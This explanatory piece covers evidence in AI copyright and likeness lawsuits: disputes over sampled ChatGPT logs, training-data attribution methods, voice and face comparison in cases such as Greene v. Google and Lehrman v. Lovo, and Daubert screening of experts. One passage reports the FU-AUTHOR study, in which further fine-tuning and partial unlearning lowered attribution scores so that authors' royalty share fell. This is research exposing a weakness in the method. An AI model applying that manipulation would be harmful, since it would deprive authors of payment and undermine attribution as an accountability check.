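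The publishers have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. They also want the court to find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of retrieved articles, and to tell the jury so. Such a finding would go well beyond replacing a lost sample, since the publishers' own experts calculated rates of verbatim copying as low as OpenAI's.

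Mealey's reported that OpenAI rejects the publishers' account. OpenAI had argued earlier that it could not identify and preserve only the conversations that contained the publishers' content. The publishers reply that Project Giraffe had already built tools to search conversations. Judge Wang said at a hearing in February 2026 that there was an ongoing issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied with her May order, but that was not a finding of misconduct. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the July sanctions motion.

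PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI again cited the disputed figure of 24 instances in 20 million conversations in a brief of October 23. The publishers have asked for summary judgment on ChatGPT-style outputs only against Microsoft. According to PPC Land, they believe the issue won't be ready for decision against OpenAI until the court rules on sanctions.

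### What a rare copy proves

One log can be enough to prove that a model copied a work. If a user typed a short question and ChatGPT answered with 43 consecutive words of distinctive prose from a *Times* article, the rarity of such answers doesn't make this one a coincidence. Similarly, one likely UK user was enough in the *Getty* trademark ruling.

A copied passage of 29 or 43 words may contain too little protected expression to be substantially similar to the article, and therefore to infringe. OpenAI notes in its brief that a claim over any particular output would need its own analysis. A court would compare the individual texts, so the overall rate of copying would help neither OpenAI nor the publishers.

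Rarity matters much more for fair use. OpenAI relies on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit ruled that Google could scan whole books and show users short excerpts. The court accepted that this might reduce sales somewhat, but required a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market for the work. The authors' researchers in that case obtained 16% of a book, which OpenAI compares with the average of less than 4.4% obtained by the publishers' experts. OpenAI adds that Google displayed its excerpts on purpose, whereas ChatGPT regurgitates by accident.

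The comparison helps OpenAI but is imperfect. One figure is an average over many articles and the other is the result for one book, and excerpts of equal length may differ in how well they replace the original. A low rate of verbatim copying also does not show how often answers give readers the substance of an article in other words. The publishers argue that such answers replace visits to their sites, while OpenAI replies that nobody owns the facts in them.

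Doubts about the sample could hurt OpenAI more than the publishers. The publishers have to find copies to prove that ChatGPT's outputs infringe, so missing conversations may deprive them of evidence. But OpenAI has to prove fair use, and it relies on the low rate to do so. If the court decides that the 20 million conversations are unreliable, OpenAI would lose its best evidence that copies are rare, while the publishers would still have the copies they found.

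## Can attribution methods identify the training item behind an output?

An output log may show that a user received Whelan's chorus without pasting it in, but not which training items led Songmill to produce it. Training-data attribution methods try to identify those items by estimating how much each one contributed to a given output. This goes further than showing that a work was in the training data, because Songmill could have trained on "Tin Boats" but learned the chorus from an older ballad.

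### Retraining without the song

The ideal experiment would be to retrain Songmill from scratch without "Tin Boats", changing nothing else, and then enter the listener's prompt. If the original model can produce the chorus and the new one cannot, the song was a but-for cause of the output.

Since generation involves chance, an expert would compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the chorus. Researchers call the difference in loss the leave-one-out effect:

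effect of an item = loss on the output without the item − loss on the output with it

A positive effect means the item made the output more likely. Even small effects matter because the loss is an average per token, so an effect of 0.1 makes a 50-token passage about 150 times as probable.

Training also involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the data, so two models trained on the same data will differ. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared this random variation with the variation caused by training on different random subsets of the data. The random variance was 3.43 times the variance due to the data for a small image classifier, and 0.19 and 0.39 times for two small language models. Removing one song from a million would change the data far less than drawing a different random subset,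 and the random variation would be as large as before.

Experts can average out the effect of chance by repeating the experiment, but this takes many training runs. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 passages from a training set of only 1,024, using the smallest version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. They repeated the experiment 50 times, each time training one model on everything and 50 models that each lacked one passage, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Whelan would need far fewer because she already suspects a particular song, but almost no claimant could retrain a large commercial model even once.

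Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that averaging over training runs shows how newly trained models would tend to behave without an item. A court, however, would want to know about the model that made the clip. If an expert fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, any difference between two runs comes from the data alone. She can do this only if the developer kept a complete record of how it trained the model.

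### Estimating the effect

Most attribution methods try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. Many start from the influence function, a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s:

influence = gₒᵀ H⁻¹ gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient of the training item, a list with one number per weight showing how the loss on that item would change if the weight rose slightly. gₒ is the same kind of list for the output. H, the Hessian, is a table showing how the gradient over the whole training set changes as the weights change. Multiplying gₜ by the inverse of H, written H⁻¹, estimates how the weights would shift if the item counted for slightly more in training. The final step (ᵀ) multiplies each estimated shift by the matching entry in gₒ and adds up the results. A high score means that learning the item also made the output more likely.

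A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, too many to compute. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, replaces it with much smaller tables for each layer. TRAK instead shrinks every gradient to a far shorter list by random projection, which roughly preserves how the gradients compare. LoGra does the projection layer by layer. Li and colleagues compressed the results further and could then score 3.8 million examples for a model with 70 billion parameters. Those examples came from fine-tuning, which uses far less text than a large model's main training.

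Other methods follow the course of training instead of looking only at the finished model. TracIn compares gradients at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results. MAGIC works backward through every training step to calculate exactly how fast the output would change if each item counted for slightly more or less. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation predicts how removing any subset of the data would change an output. But each new output needs its own calculation through the entire training process.

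Similarity search takes much less computation and doesn't require the defendant's model weights. Software converts the output and every training item into lists of numbers that describe their content, then finds the training items whose numbers are closest to the output's. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to list each picture's visible features, such as a garment's shape and pattern, and ranked training pictures by the features they shared with the output. A person can check the listed features, but shared features are evidence only that two pictures are similar, not that one influenced the other.

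For text, an expert can also search the training data for the output's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this across the trillions of tokens used to train the Allen Institute's OLMo models, in 4.5 seconds on average. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes the steps of a similar tool. From each position in the output, the software finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It then favors runs made of rare words and retrieves up to ten documents containing each.

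Exact tracing requires access to the training data, and small changes to the output can make it fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. Even a perfect match doesn't show which copy the model learned from.

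### How well the estimates match retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers often train many models on random subsets of the data and check whether the method correctly ranks the subsets by their effect on an output. The method's score is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than guessing. Random variation between training runs lowers the score. For the image classifier that Vary and colleagues studied, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 if researchers trained one model per subset.

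MAGIC predicts almost perfectly how removing training data changes a model's behavior when the starting weights and data order are fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of an image classifier's training data and found a correlation of 0.96 between the predicted and actual effects, against 0.25 for older methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. An expert can therefore calculate how training data affects a model's behavior, provided that she can replay the training exactly.

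Single items are harder to identify for the methods that need only the finished model. In the 2,550-run experiment, LoGra's scores correlated at 0.36 with the true effects of removing individual passages, and the newer method's at 0.40. Li and colleagues had averaged the scores over 50 trained models, which no litigant could do. But they chose the passages at random, and most of those passages probably had little effect on any given output, so a memorized chorus should be easier to pick out.

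They also found that the training examples most similar to an output aren't always the ones that influence it most. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, an AI judge rated the examples retrieved by similarity search as more relevant to the query than those retrieved by LoGra (2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale). But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on the retrieved examples, those from similarity search raised the probability of the answer only about a quarter as much as LoGra's did.

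The usual test for images is to retrain the model without the training items that a method ranks highest. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues ran this test on 110 generated pictures in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), using a model trained on about 100,000 photographs. The table shows how much the loss on a generated picture rose, in thousandths, after retraining without the top-ranked photographs.

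| Method | Time per picture | Top 500 removed | Top 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| Similarity search | 12 milliseconds | 4.76 | 8.06 |
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 5.18 | 7.05 |
| Similarity search trained to imitate unlearning | 19 milliseconds | 5.28 | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for image generators | 47 seconds | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Unlearning | 2.3 hours | 5.83 | 10.70 |

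The unlearning method adjusts the model to forget the generated picture, then checks which training photographs the model has become worse at reconstructing. It did best, but the effect on the picture kept growing as Wang and colleagues removed thousands of photographs, so each picture evidently drew on a great many of them. A photographer with one image in the dataset could not use such a result to show that a picture depended on hers. Wang and colleagues could not run this removal test on Stable Diffusion because repeated retraining would have cost too much.

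*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that stylistic influence in text also typically comes from many passages rather than one. The study checked its method by removing the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages, at most 0.6% of the training set, and fully retraining the model, but only for four test samples.

Attribution for music has an additional problem because some recordings score highly for almost every output. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored each segment's influence on 480 outputs. Depending on the method and model, a pattern common to all outputs accounted for between 1.4% and 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. This share was lowest for TRAK and highest for TracIn. A high score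 may therefore mean only that a segment helped the model make music in general.

Han and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the scores, removed the 10% of segments with the highest remaining scores for one prompt, and fine-tuned the models again. The outputs for that prompt lost 0.3% to 2.3% more probability per token than related outputs did. The scores therefore reflected real influence, but producing that effect required removing 3,000 segments.

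*ARIA* (2026) also objects that a single score does not show which aspect of a song influenced the output. Whelan would need to know whether Songmill took her melody, which copyright may protect, or only something like her tempo, which it does not. Researchers have only recently begun to compare attribution methods for music systematically. *TrueMuse* (2026) introduced what it calls the first benchmark for music generated from text prompts, using models fine-tuned on known sources.

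### Five hundred copies of one lyric

Even exact retraining can give a misleading answer when the training data contains many copies. Suppose that 500 web pages carry the lyrics to "Tin Boats", and that Songmill, trained on all of them, produces the chorus in 20% of tries. Removing any single page might lower that figure only to 19.99%, while removing all 500 might lower it to practically zero. Each page would then fail the but-for test, even though together the pages account for practically every appearance of the chorus. The 500 individual effects would add up to 5 percentage points, about a quarter of the combined effect.

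*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that a training record's influence on the model's handling of that same record averaged 1.410 when the record was unique and 0.495 when it had near-duplicates. The most influential item had 9.1 times the influence of the next for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. Yet a record with near-duplicates can be easier to extract, so the leave-one-out effect may be smallest for the works that a model has memorized best.

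Gradient-based scores can err in the opposite direction. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that two near-duplicates may each look highly influential, although adding both to the training data has about the same effect as adding one. Summing their scores counts the same influence twice. The paper's method accounts for this overlap, and it predicted the results of retraining without whole groups of training items better than earlier influence methods did.

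Repetition can also keep a method from finding the right documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10% of them. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. A simple keyword search did well throughout, because the invented names were distinctive.

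Part of the cause is how the methods measure loss. The usual gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the token. If the model gives a word a 99% probability, this factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its size. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document only by its highest-scoring words, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The problem should be particularly bad for memorized lyrics, since the model gives each word a probability close to 1.

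The better experiment for Whelan is to remove every copy of her lyrics at once. She owns the lyrics wherever they appear, and Songmill's maker collected all 500 pages, so the experiment should test whether the output would have appeared if the company had used none of them. Finding every copy is difficult, as Liu and colleagues discovered with reprinted news stories. The removed group should also contain only items that include the expression she claims, because Songmill could not have produced the chorus without any folk songs either, and Whelan doesn't own folk music.

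Courts have faced multiple sufficient causes outside copyright. In the standard example, two separate fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the but-for test, yet US courts have generally been willing to treat each as a cause. Some courts ask whether a fire was a substantial factor in the damage. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, treats each act as a cause if it would have been enough on its own.

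A single web page might not be enough to make a model memorize a song. Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. If 500 training pages contain the song and any 50 would have been enough, each page counts as a cause because it belongs to some group of 50 that would not have been enough without it.

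Whelan would need these rules only if the copies differed in legal status. Suppose Songmill's maker had a license for 300 of the pages and scraped the other 200 without permission. Removing the 200 would leave the output almost unchanged, so the unlicensed copying would fail the but-for test. It would still count as a cause under the rules for multiple sufficient causes. Those rules developed mainly in cases of physical harm, and a court would have to decide whether to extend them to copyright.

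### Infringement as dependence

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, by the economists Liang and Lu (2026), proposes making the ideal experiment the legal test. Under its criterion, an output infringes a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in the training data. This would cover outputs that copy no protected expression. Its example is a passage ChatGPT wrote in the manner of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, which shares no text with the novel but might have been impossible without it.

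One model treats each work as a point in space and assumes that a generator can produce anything between existing works. If the only two works are at 0 and 1 on a line, an output at 0.3 depends on both, because the generator could not produce it if either were removed. If an imitation of the first work is then added at 0.01, the generator can produce the same output without the work at 0, so under this model the output no longer infringes that work.

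The example shows the proposal's main weakness, that imitations reduce the protection of the original. Liang and Lu prove more generally that adding an infringing output to the body of existing works always enlarges the set of outputs that infringe nothing. They also accept that a very close copy could be permitted if the system had another way to produce it. If new works depart only gradually from old ones, the share of permitted outputs approaches 100% as the training data grows. Individual works would stay essential only in fields where radically new works keep appearing.

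The model also extends to groups of works, so a novelist could sue over a whole catalog, or several owners could sue together. Plaintiffs could then prove dependence on the group even if they couldn't prove dependence on any single work in it. This would solve the problem of the 500 lyrics pages if the law treated them as one work, but it again raises the question of who may form a group.

A chatbot can also generate almost any sequence, if only with a tiny probability, so a court would have to decide how much less likely an output must become when the work is left out of training. Someone would still have to estimate the output's probability without the work. Liang and Lu acknowledge that retraining is usually infeasible and suggest machine unlearning, which tries to remove an item's influence from a finished model. *No Encore* (2025) found that existing unlearning methods did not work when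 applied directly to text-to-music models, and made their other outputs worse.

The other suggestion is to compare independently trained models. If models trained without "Tin Boats" also produce the chorus, the song was not essential to the output. If they never produce it, that is evidence that the song was essential. This comparison is much cheaper than retraining, but the models differ in many other ways, and the expert has to know that the developers left the song out of the training data.

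Liang and Lu offer the criterion as a complement to existing copyright rules. Unlike a search of the training data, it covers copyright laundering, where a later model's outputs may still depend on a novel that only an earlier model trained on.

### Payment by attribution

Some researchers, companies and collecting societies want to use attribution scores to pay authors a share of the revenue from each output. Han and colleagues warn that part of every payment could then go to the same few recordings, whatever the user asked for.

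A developer could also lower the scores. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November on a very small language model trained on 20 books, of which 15 earned royalties and 5 were free to use. For each output, a neutral third party would pay for the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores. At first, 72 cents of every dollar went to the writers of the 15 royalty-earning books.

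The researchers then trained the model further on the 15 books. The authors' share fell by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra. A model that has learned a text well has small gradients on it, so the text's score drops. When they also made the model partly unlearn the free books, which raised those books' scores, the authors' share fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. In a separate demonstration, the model kept producing text about Luke and the Death Star while George Lucas's share under TRAK fell from 45 cents to 10 cents.

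Keating and colleagues argue that such a payment system rewards a company for using authors' work more intensively. The company would not have to break any rule or even know which attribution method the third party used. But in the strongest version of the manipulation, the model's accuracy at predicting unseen text from the authors' books fell from 68% to 48%, although an AI judge recognized their styles in its outputs more often than before. A company might not accept that loss to save on royalties. The milder version reduced accuracy less but saved much less money, and nobody has shown that either version would work on a large commercial model.

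Developers could also lower a work's score by accident, through ordinary fine-tuning after the main training. A low score is therefore poor evidence that an output did not depend on that work.

### Attribution scores in a lawsuit

The judges in *Ross* and the two *GEMA* cases found copying without using attribution scores. In a case like Whelan's, scores would be most useful in discovery, for choosing which of millions of training items to examine. Mistakes matter less there because someone then reads or listens to the chosen items. An AI evaluator assessed the top-ranked example for each of 1,000 queries to the 70-billion-parameter model. It rated 41% of LoGra's examples completely irrelevant, compared with 16% for the method of Li and colleagues.

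Using a score as proof that one item caused an output would be much riskier. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a desired claim, despite negative results from other methods. A court could reduce that risk by making each side name its method before running it and disclose every result. It could also require a test of each method on the defendant's own model, using items whose influence is already known, such as documents added late in training that the developer can leave out of a second run.

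## How is a synthetic voice or face linked to a real person?

To win a likeness claim, a person has to show that people would recognize her in the output, that the use was unauthorized, and that it was to the defendant's advantage. Two cases from long before generative AI show that how the defendant achieved the resemblance may not matter.

### Sound-alikes

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial. When she declined, it hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The agency had a license for the song, and the commercial contained no recording of Midler. The Ninth Circuit still let her sue, holding that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product is a wrong under California common law. To show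 that listeners recognized the voice as hers, Midler cited people who had told her the commercial sounded exactly like her.

The Ninth Circuit applied the same rule in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). The singer Tom Waits refused on principle to do commercials, so an agency advertising corn chips hired a musician who had been imitating him for years. The agency's lawyer had warned that using a sound-alike could lead to a lawsuit. A jury awarded Waits more than $2 million, and the court upheld most of it. Neither singer had to prove that anyone had copied a recording.

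The rule applies only to a voice that is "widely known". If the voice in the Songmill clip also sounded like Whelan's, she would have trouble showing that hers is. New York's statute, which doesn't require fame, prohibits using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act more directly changed what a claimant has to prove. It defines a person's voice to include a simulation of it, so a claimant there doesn't have to show that the sound came from her own recordings.

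### What training evidence adds

Training evidence is most useful when the company says it recorded someone else. *Midler* is about deliberate imitation, and an actor who happens to sound like a celebrity is entitled to work. Records of how the company made its synthetic voice can show whether the resemblance was deliberate. Vondran (2026), in *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*, lists records a claimant might ask for, including the instructions to the actor, the recordings used in fine-tuning, and any messages in which developers mentioned the claimant by name.

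Those records are also relevant to intent. California's right-of-publicity statute covers only "knowing" use, and it may require use of the claimant's actual voice. Midler's statutory claim failed because the voice in the commercial was the backup singer's, and she won only under the common law. If courts keep reading the statute this way, a claimant suing under it may have to prove that the company used her recordings.

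A claimant can also sue for copyright infringement over the copying of the recordings themselves, but must then prove that they were used in training. Copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds, so an imitation does not infringe it, however close it is. Federal copyright law also overrides state likeness claims that merely restate a copyright claim.

That conflict came up in a suit against Google by David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*. Greene says that the male host in NotebookLM, Google's tool for turning documents into podcast-style conversations, has his voice. Google argued that his complaint was really about the copying of his broadcasts, which would make it a copyright case for the federal courts. In July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) and sent the case back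 to state court. Judge Charles Breyer reasoned that Greene's claims concern the product's output, and called them "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor". He added that an unfair competition claim based on the copying itself would be preempted. Greene can therefore use training evidence to explain how Google came to imitate him, but he risks losing a state claim if he asks to be paid for the copying.

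### An admission: *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Two New York voice actors had the most direct evidence of any recent claimants. *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025) sets out their account, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. In 2019 and 2020, people working for Lovo, which sells synthetic voice-overs, anonymously hired Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman through a freelance website, paying her $400 and him $1,200. They told Lehrman that his recordings were for internal research and Sage that hers were test scripts for radio ads. The two later heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice, and the podcast's producers confirmed that they had used Lovo.

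Friends, colleagues and audio professionals said the voice was Lehrman's, but the actors hardly needed this evidence because Lovo had acknowledged using their recordings. When their lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had made its characters "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman" from those recordings, and argued only that it had permission. Lovo had also played Sage's real voice and the clone side by side in a pitch to investors.

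Even so, Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) reports that Judge Oetken dismissed the copyright claim over training but let the actors try again. They had not alleged enough facts about how the training occurred. An admission that recordings went into a clone establishes whose voice was cloned, but a copyright claimant has to identify the acts of copying. The judge also dismissed the claim that the clones' speech infringed the recordings, because copyright does not protect the qualities of a voice. Fredrikson reports that one copyright claim survived, over Lovo's alleged use of an original recording in its promotional materials.

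The actors had more success with their state claims, and the judge allowed them to proceed for breach of contract and under New York's consumer protection law and likeness statute. According to Fredrikson, he held that the state's newer "digital replica" provision could plausibly apply to voice clones even without an image.

No court is likely to test this evidence at trial soon. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the judge halted the case in late May after Lovo filed for liquidation, listing assets of about $245,000. The pause came before a hearing on another motion to dismiss, scheduled for June 16, so the training claim remains unresolved.

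In *Vacker v. ElevenLabs*, filed in Delaware in 2024, the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett alleged that two of the company's stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam", were copies of their own, and that the company had bypassed the digital locks on audiobooks to get the recordings. The parties settled before the court ruled on whether the voices matched or whether the company had trained on the narrators' work.

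Other narrators have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems and other voice technology. The companies asked federal judges in August to dismiss those suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

### How experts compare voices

Without an admission, a claimant may turn to forensic voice comparison. The method comes from criminal cases, where the usual question is whether the person on an intercepted call is the suspect. An expert collects recordings of the known speaker and of the disputed voice, as similar as possible in length and sound quality. A neural network converts each recording into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person, whatever the words, and different lists for different people.

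The expert then calculates how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, usually as a cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The score is not a probability, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the speakers are the same. The same score can also mean different things in different software.

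To interpret the score, the expert needs a reference population. She scores many pairs of recordings by the same speaker, and many pairs by different speakers who resemble the people in the case in sex, accent and manner of speaking. She then divides how often the observed score occurs among same-speaker pairs by how often it occurs among different-speaker pairs. The result is a likelihood ratio, the measure of evidence also used for membership inference.

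The software is very accurate on clean recordings. Developers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Koluguri, Park and Ginsburg (2021) reported 0.68% for TitaNet, an Nvidia model, on interviews with celebrities. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020) reported 0.87% for ECAPA-TDNN, another widely used design, but 2.12% when they compared only speakers of the same sex and nationality. The likelihood ratio of a match fell from about 114 to about 46 because the people in the comparison group were more alike. Comparing broadcasters trained to speak in a similar style might lower the ratio further.

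All of those tests used human speakers. A synthetic voice has no speaker, so the usual question of whether two recordings come from the same person doesn't quite apply. The expert has to judge whether the company made the voice from the claimant's recordings or from someone else's. To do that, she would need similarity scores for synthetic voices of known origin, some made from recordings of the person they are compared with and others from recordings of a different person with a similar delivery. If the second kind often score as high as the first, a high score is weak evidence that the company used the claimant's recordings.

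### The score in Greene's complaint

Greene (2026), in *Greene v. Google*, relies on listeners and an unnamed forensic company. The complaint reports the company's result as a "confidence rating of 53-60%", on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google used his voice to train the software behind NotebookLM. An email attached to the complaint shows that the company got these figures by running four speaker-recognition programs, which gave similarity scores between 0.53 and 0.61. The company restated the scores as percentages and described them as confidence that Google had trained on Greene's voice, which the programs don't measure.

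The email also gives scores for other NPR hosts as controls. The table shows those for men.

| Voices compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Greene and the AI host | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| A. Martínez and the AI host | 0.28 and 0.35 |
| Three other male hosts and the AI host | Below 0.16 |
| Greene and A. Martínez | 0.24 and 0.34 |

Greene's scores are clearly the highest, and they are better evidence of resemblance than "53%" sounds. SpeechBrain, one of the four programs, treats any score above 0.25 as a match by default. But the bottom row shows that two different men can score 0.34. According to the complaint, the company considers a score above 50% "relatively high", but the scanned email appears to put that threshold at 30%. If 30% is right, Martínez would also count as a match, both to the AI host and to Greene.

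Four men are also far too few to serve as a reference population. Even if they were a random sample of broadcasters, and none scored above 0.53, up to 53% of all broadcasters could still score that high, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that fewer than 1% do would take about 300 controls, all scoring 0.53 or lower. The email also omits the name of the program that produced the control scores, so they are hard to compare with Greene's.

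Listeners had also noticed the resemblance before Greene's voice was tested, so he was not a random candidate. Listeners know many broadcasters. If one broadcaster in 1,000 would score this high by coincidence, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a group of 1,000 would, and that person is the most likely to hire a forensic company. To account for this, an expert must estimate how many other voices listeners might have recognized.

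The company's chief executive nevertheless gave a "confident opinion" that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice. The scores can't support that, because they would look much the same if Google had hired an actor who sounds like Greene or told an actor to imitate him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that the lawsuit alleges training on his voice but offers no proof. Google says it hired a professional actor for the voice.

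Listeners' reactions may help Greene more. A writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, remarked in a 2024 review that one of the voices "sounded eerily like" him. The writer had no stake in the case, and nobody had asked whether the voice was Greene's. An unprompted remark like this is stronger evidence than a yes from someone who has just been told whom to listen for. But the complaint also quotes a travel-industry site that mentioned only the cadence of a "typical NPR explainer", which supports the defense that the resemblance lies in a common style. A survey could test whether people recognize Greene or only the style by asking public-radio listeners an open question about whose voice it is, and playing a second group a different synthetic voice with the same delivery.

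Greene's lawyers also filed pairs of audio clips, which are less useful. They uploaded excerpts from his show to NotebookLM and paired each one with the AI hosts' discussion of it. Both clips in each pair cover the same news story, which may make the voices seem more alike than they are.

Google could test its explanation by comparing the AI host's voice with the actor's and Greene's. If Google built the host from the actor's recordings, the host should sound more like the actor than like Greene. If it sounds more like Greene, Google would have to explain why. Even a close match to the actor would not show whether someone had told the actor to imitate Greene, so the instructions given to the actor matter as much as the audio.

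Greene should now get a chance to ask for them. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported on October 29 that a California judge had overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that the complaint would not support a legal claim even if the facts it alleged were true. The case can proceed, but no court has found that the AI voice is Greene's or that Google trained on his voice. He has brought no copyright claim over his recordings.

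### Resemblance without recordings

A synthetic voice can resemble a real person's even if the company never used that person's recordings. Many people have similar voices, and a company that wants a warm, conversational host will choose among actors who already sound like popular broadcasters. Many speech models also represent voices as points in a continuous space, so software can produce a new voice that lies between those of several speakers and happens to resemble someone else.

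In 2024, Scarlett Johansson objected that "Sky", a voice in ChatGPT, sounded like her. OpenAI said it had recorded another actress. At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others, but several of the researchers' programs ranked Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell higher. The comparison shows that Johansson had good reason to complain. But a top-2% score is weak evidence of whose recordings a company used, because about 12 of the 600 actresses would score that high and they can't all have been the source.

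Johansson did not sue, but her objection would have been stronger under *Midler* than as a claim about training. OpenAI had asked her to voice the product and she had declined, much as Midler had. Such a request can suggest deliberate imitation but doesn't prove it.

When a user supplies the voice, the useful evidence is the log of what the user uploaded, rather than the training data. For example, Microsoft's VALL-E, which its researchers described in 2023, can imitate a speaker from three seconds of recorded speech.

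### Faces

Face comparison works in nearly the same way. Software finds the face in each picture, corrects for its angle, converts each face to an embedding and compares the embeddings. Face software makes fewer mistakes than voice software. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best programs miss fewer than 1% of true matches between good-quality photographs while wrongly matching about one pair of strangers in a million. However, NIST found in 2019 that many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some demographic groups as for others.

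An AI-generated face can match a real person by coincidence. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would match any given face. A person who finds her double in an AI-generated stock picture therefore needs evidence besides the match score, such as a prompt that contained her name.

California also has a statutory test that needs no software, under which a person is identifiable from a photograph if someone looking with the naked eye can reasonably tell that it shows her. Under the state's common law, context can be enough. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the game-show host Vanna White sued over an advertisement with a robot in a wig and gown. The Ninth Circuit let her claim proceed because the robot's pose beside a game board made clear whom it represented, even though a facial comparison would have found no match.

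In many disputes over AI-made faces, the victim is easy to identify because the user started from a photograph of her or typed her name. It is harder to decide whether the company is responsible for what the user made. By the fall of 2026, women suing xAI over sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model had won two procedural rulings in California. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge let a group of them sue under pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. In September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, a judge refused to pause a proposed class action or move it to Texas. Neither ruling decided what links an image to a plaintiff or whether the company's training of the model matters. If the images began as edits of real photographs, the uploaded picture and the request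 log would identify both the person and the user, and nobody would have to examine the training data.

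## What expert testimony do courts admit?

US judges screen expert testimony before trial, so the forensic company's "confident opinion" that Google trained on David Greene's voice will help him only if a judge lets a jury hear it. Excluding an expert can end a case, because the claimant may have too little evidence left to survive summary judgment.

### Rule 702 and *Daubert*

Federal courts admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the expert must also show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule has stated this burden expressly since December 2023, because some judges had been letting juries resolve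 doubts about weak methods.

The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. Many courts had previously asked only whether scientists generally accepted a method. The US Supreme Court instead made the trial judge a gatekeeper who examines the expert's reasoning, and suggested several questions:

- Can others test the method, and have they done so?
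- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do standards control how experts carry it out?
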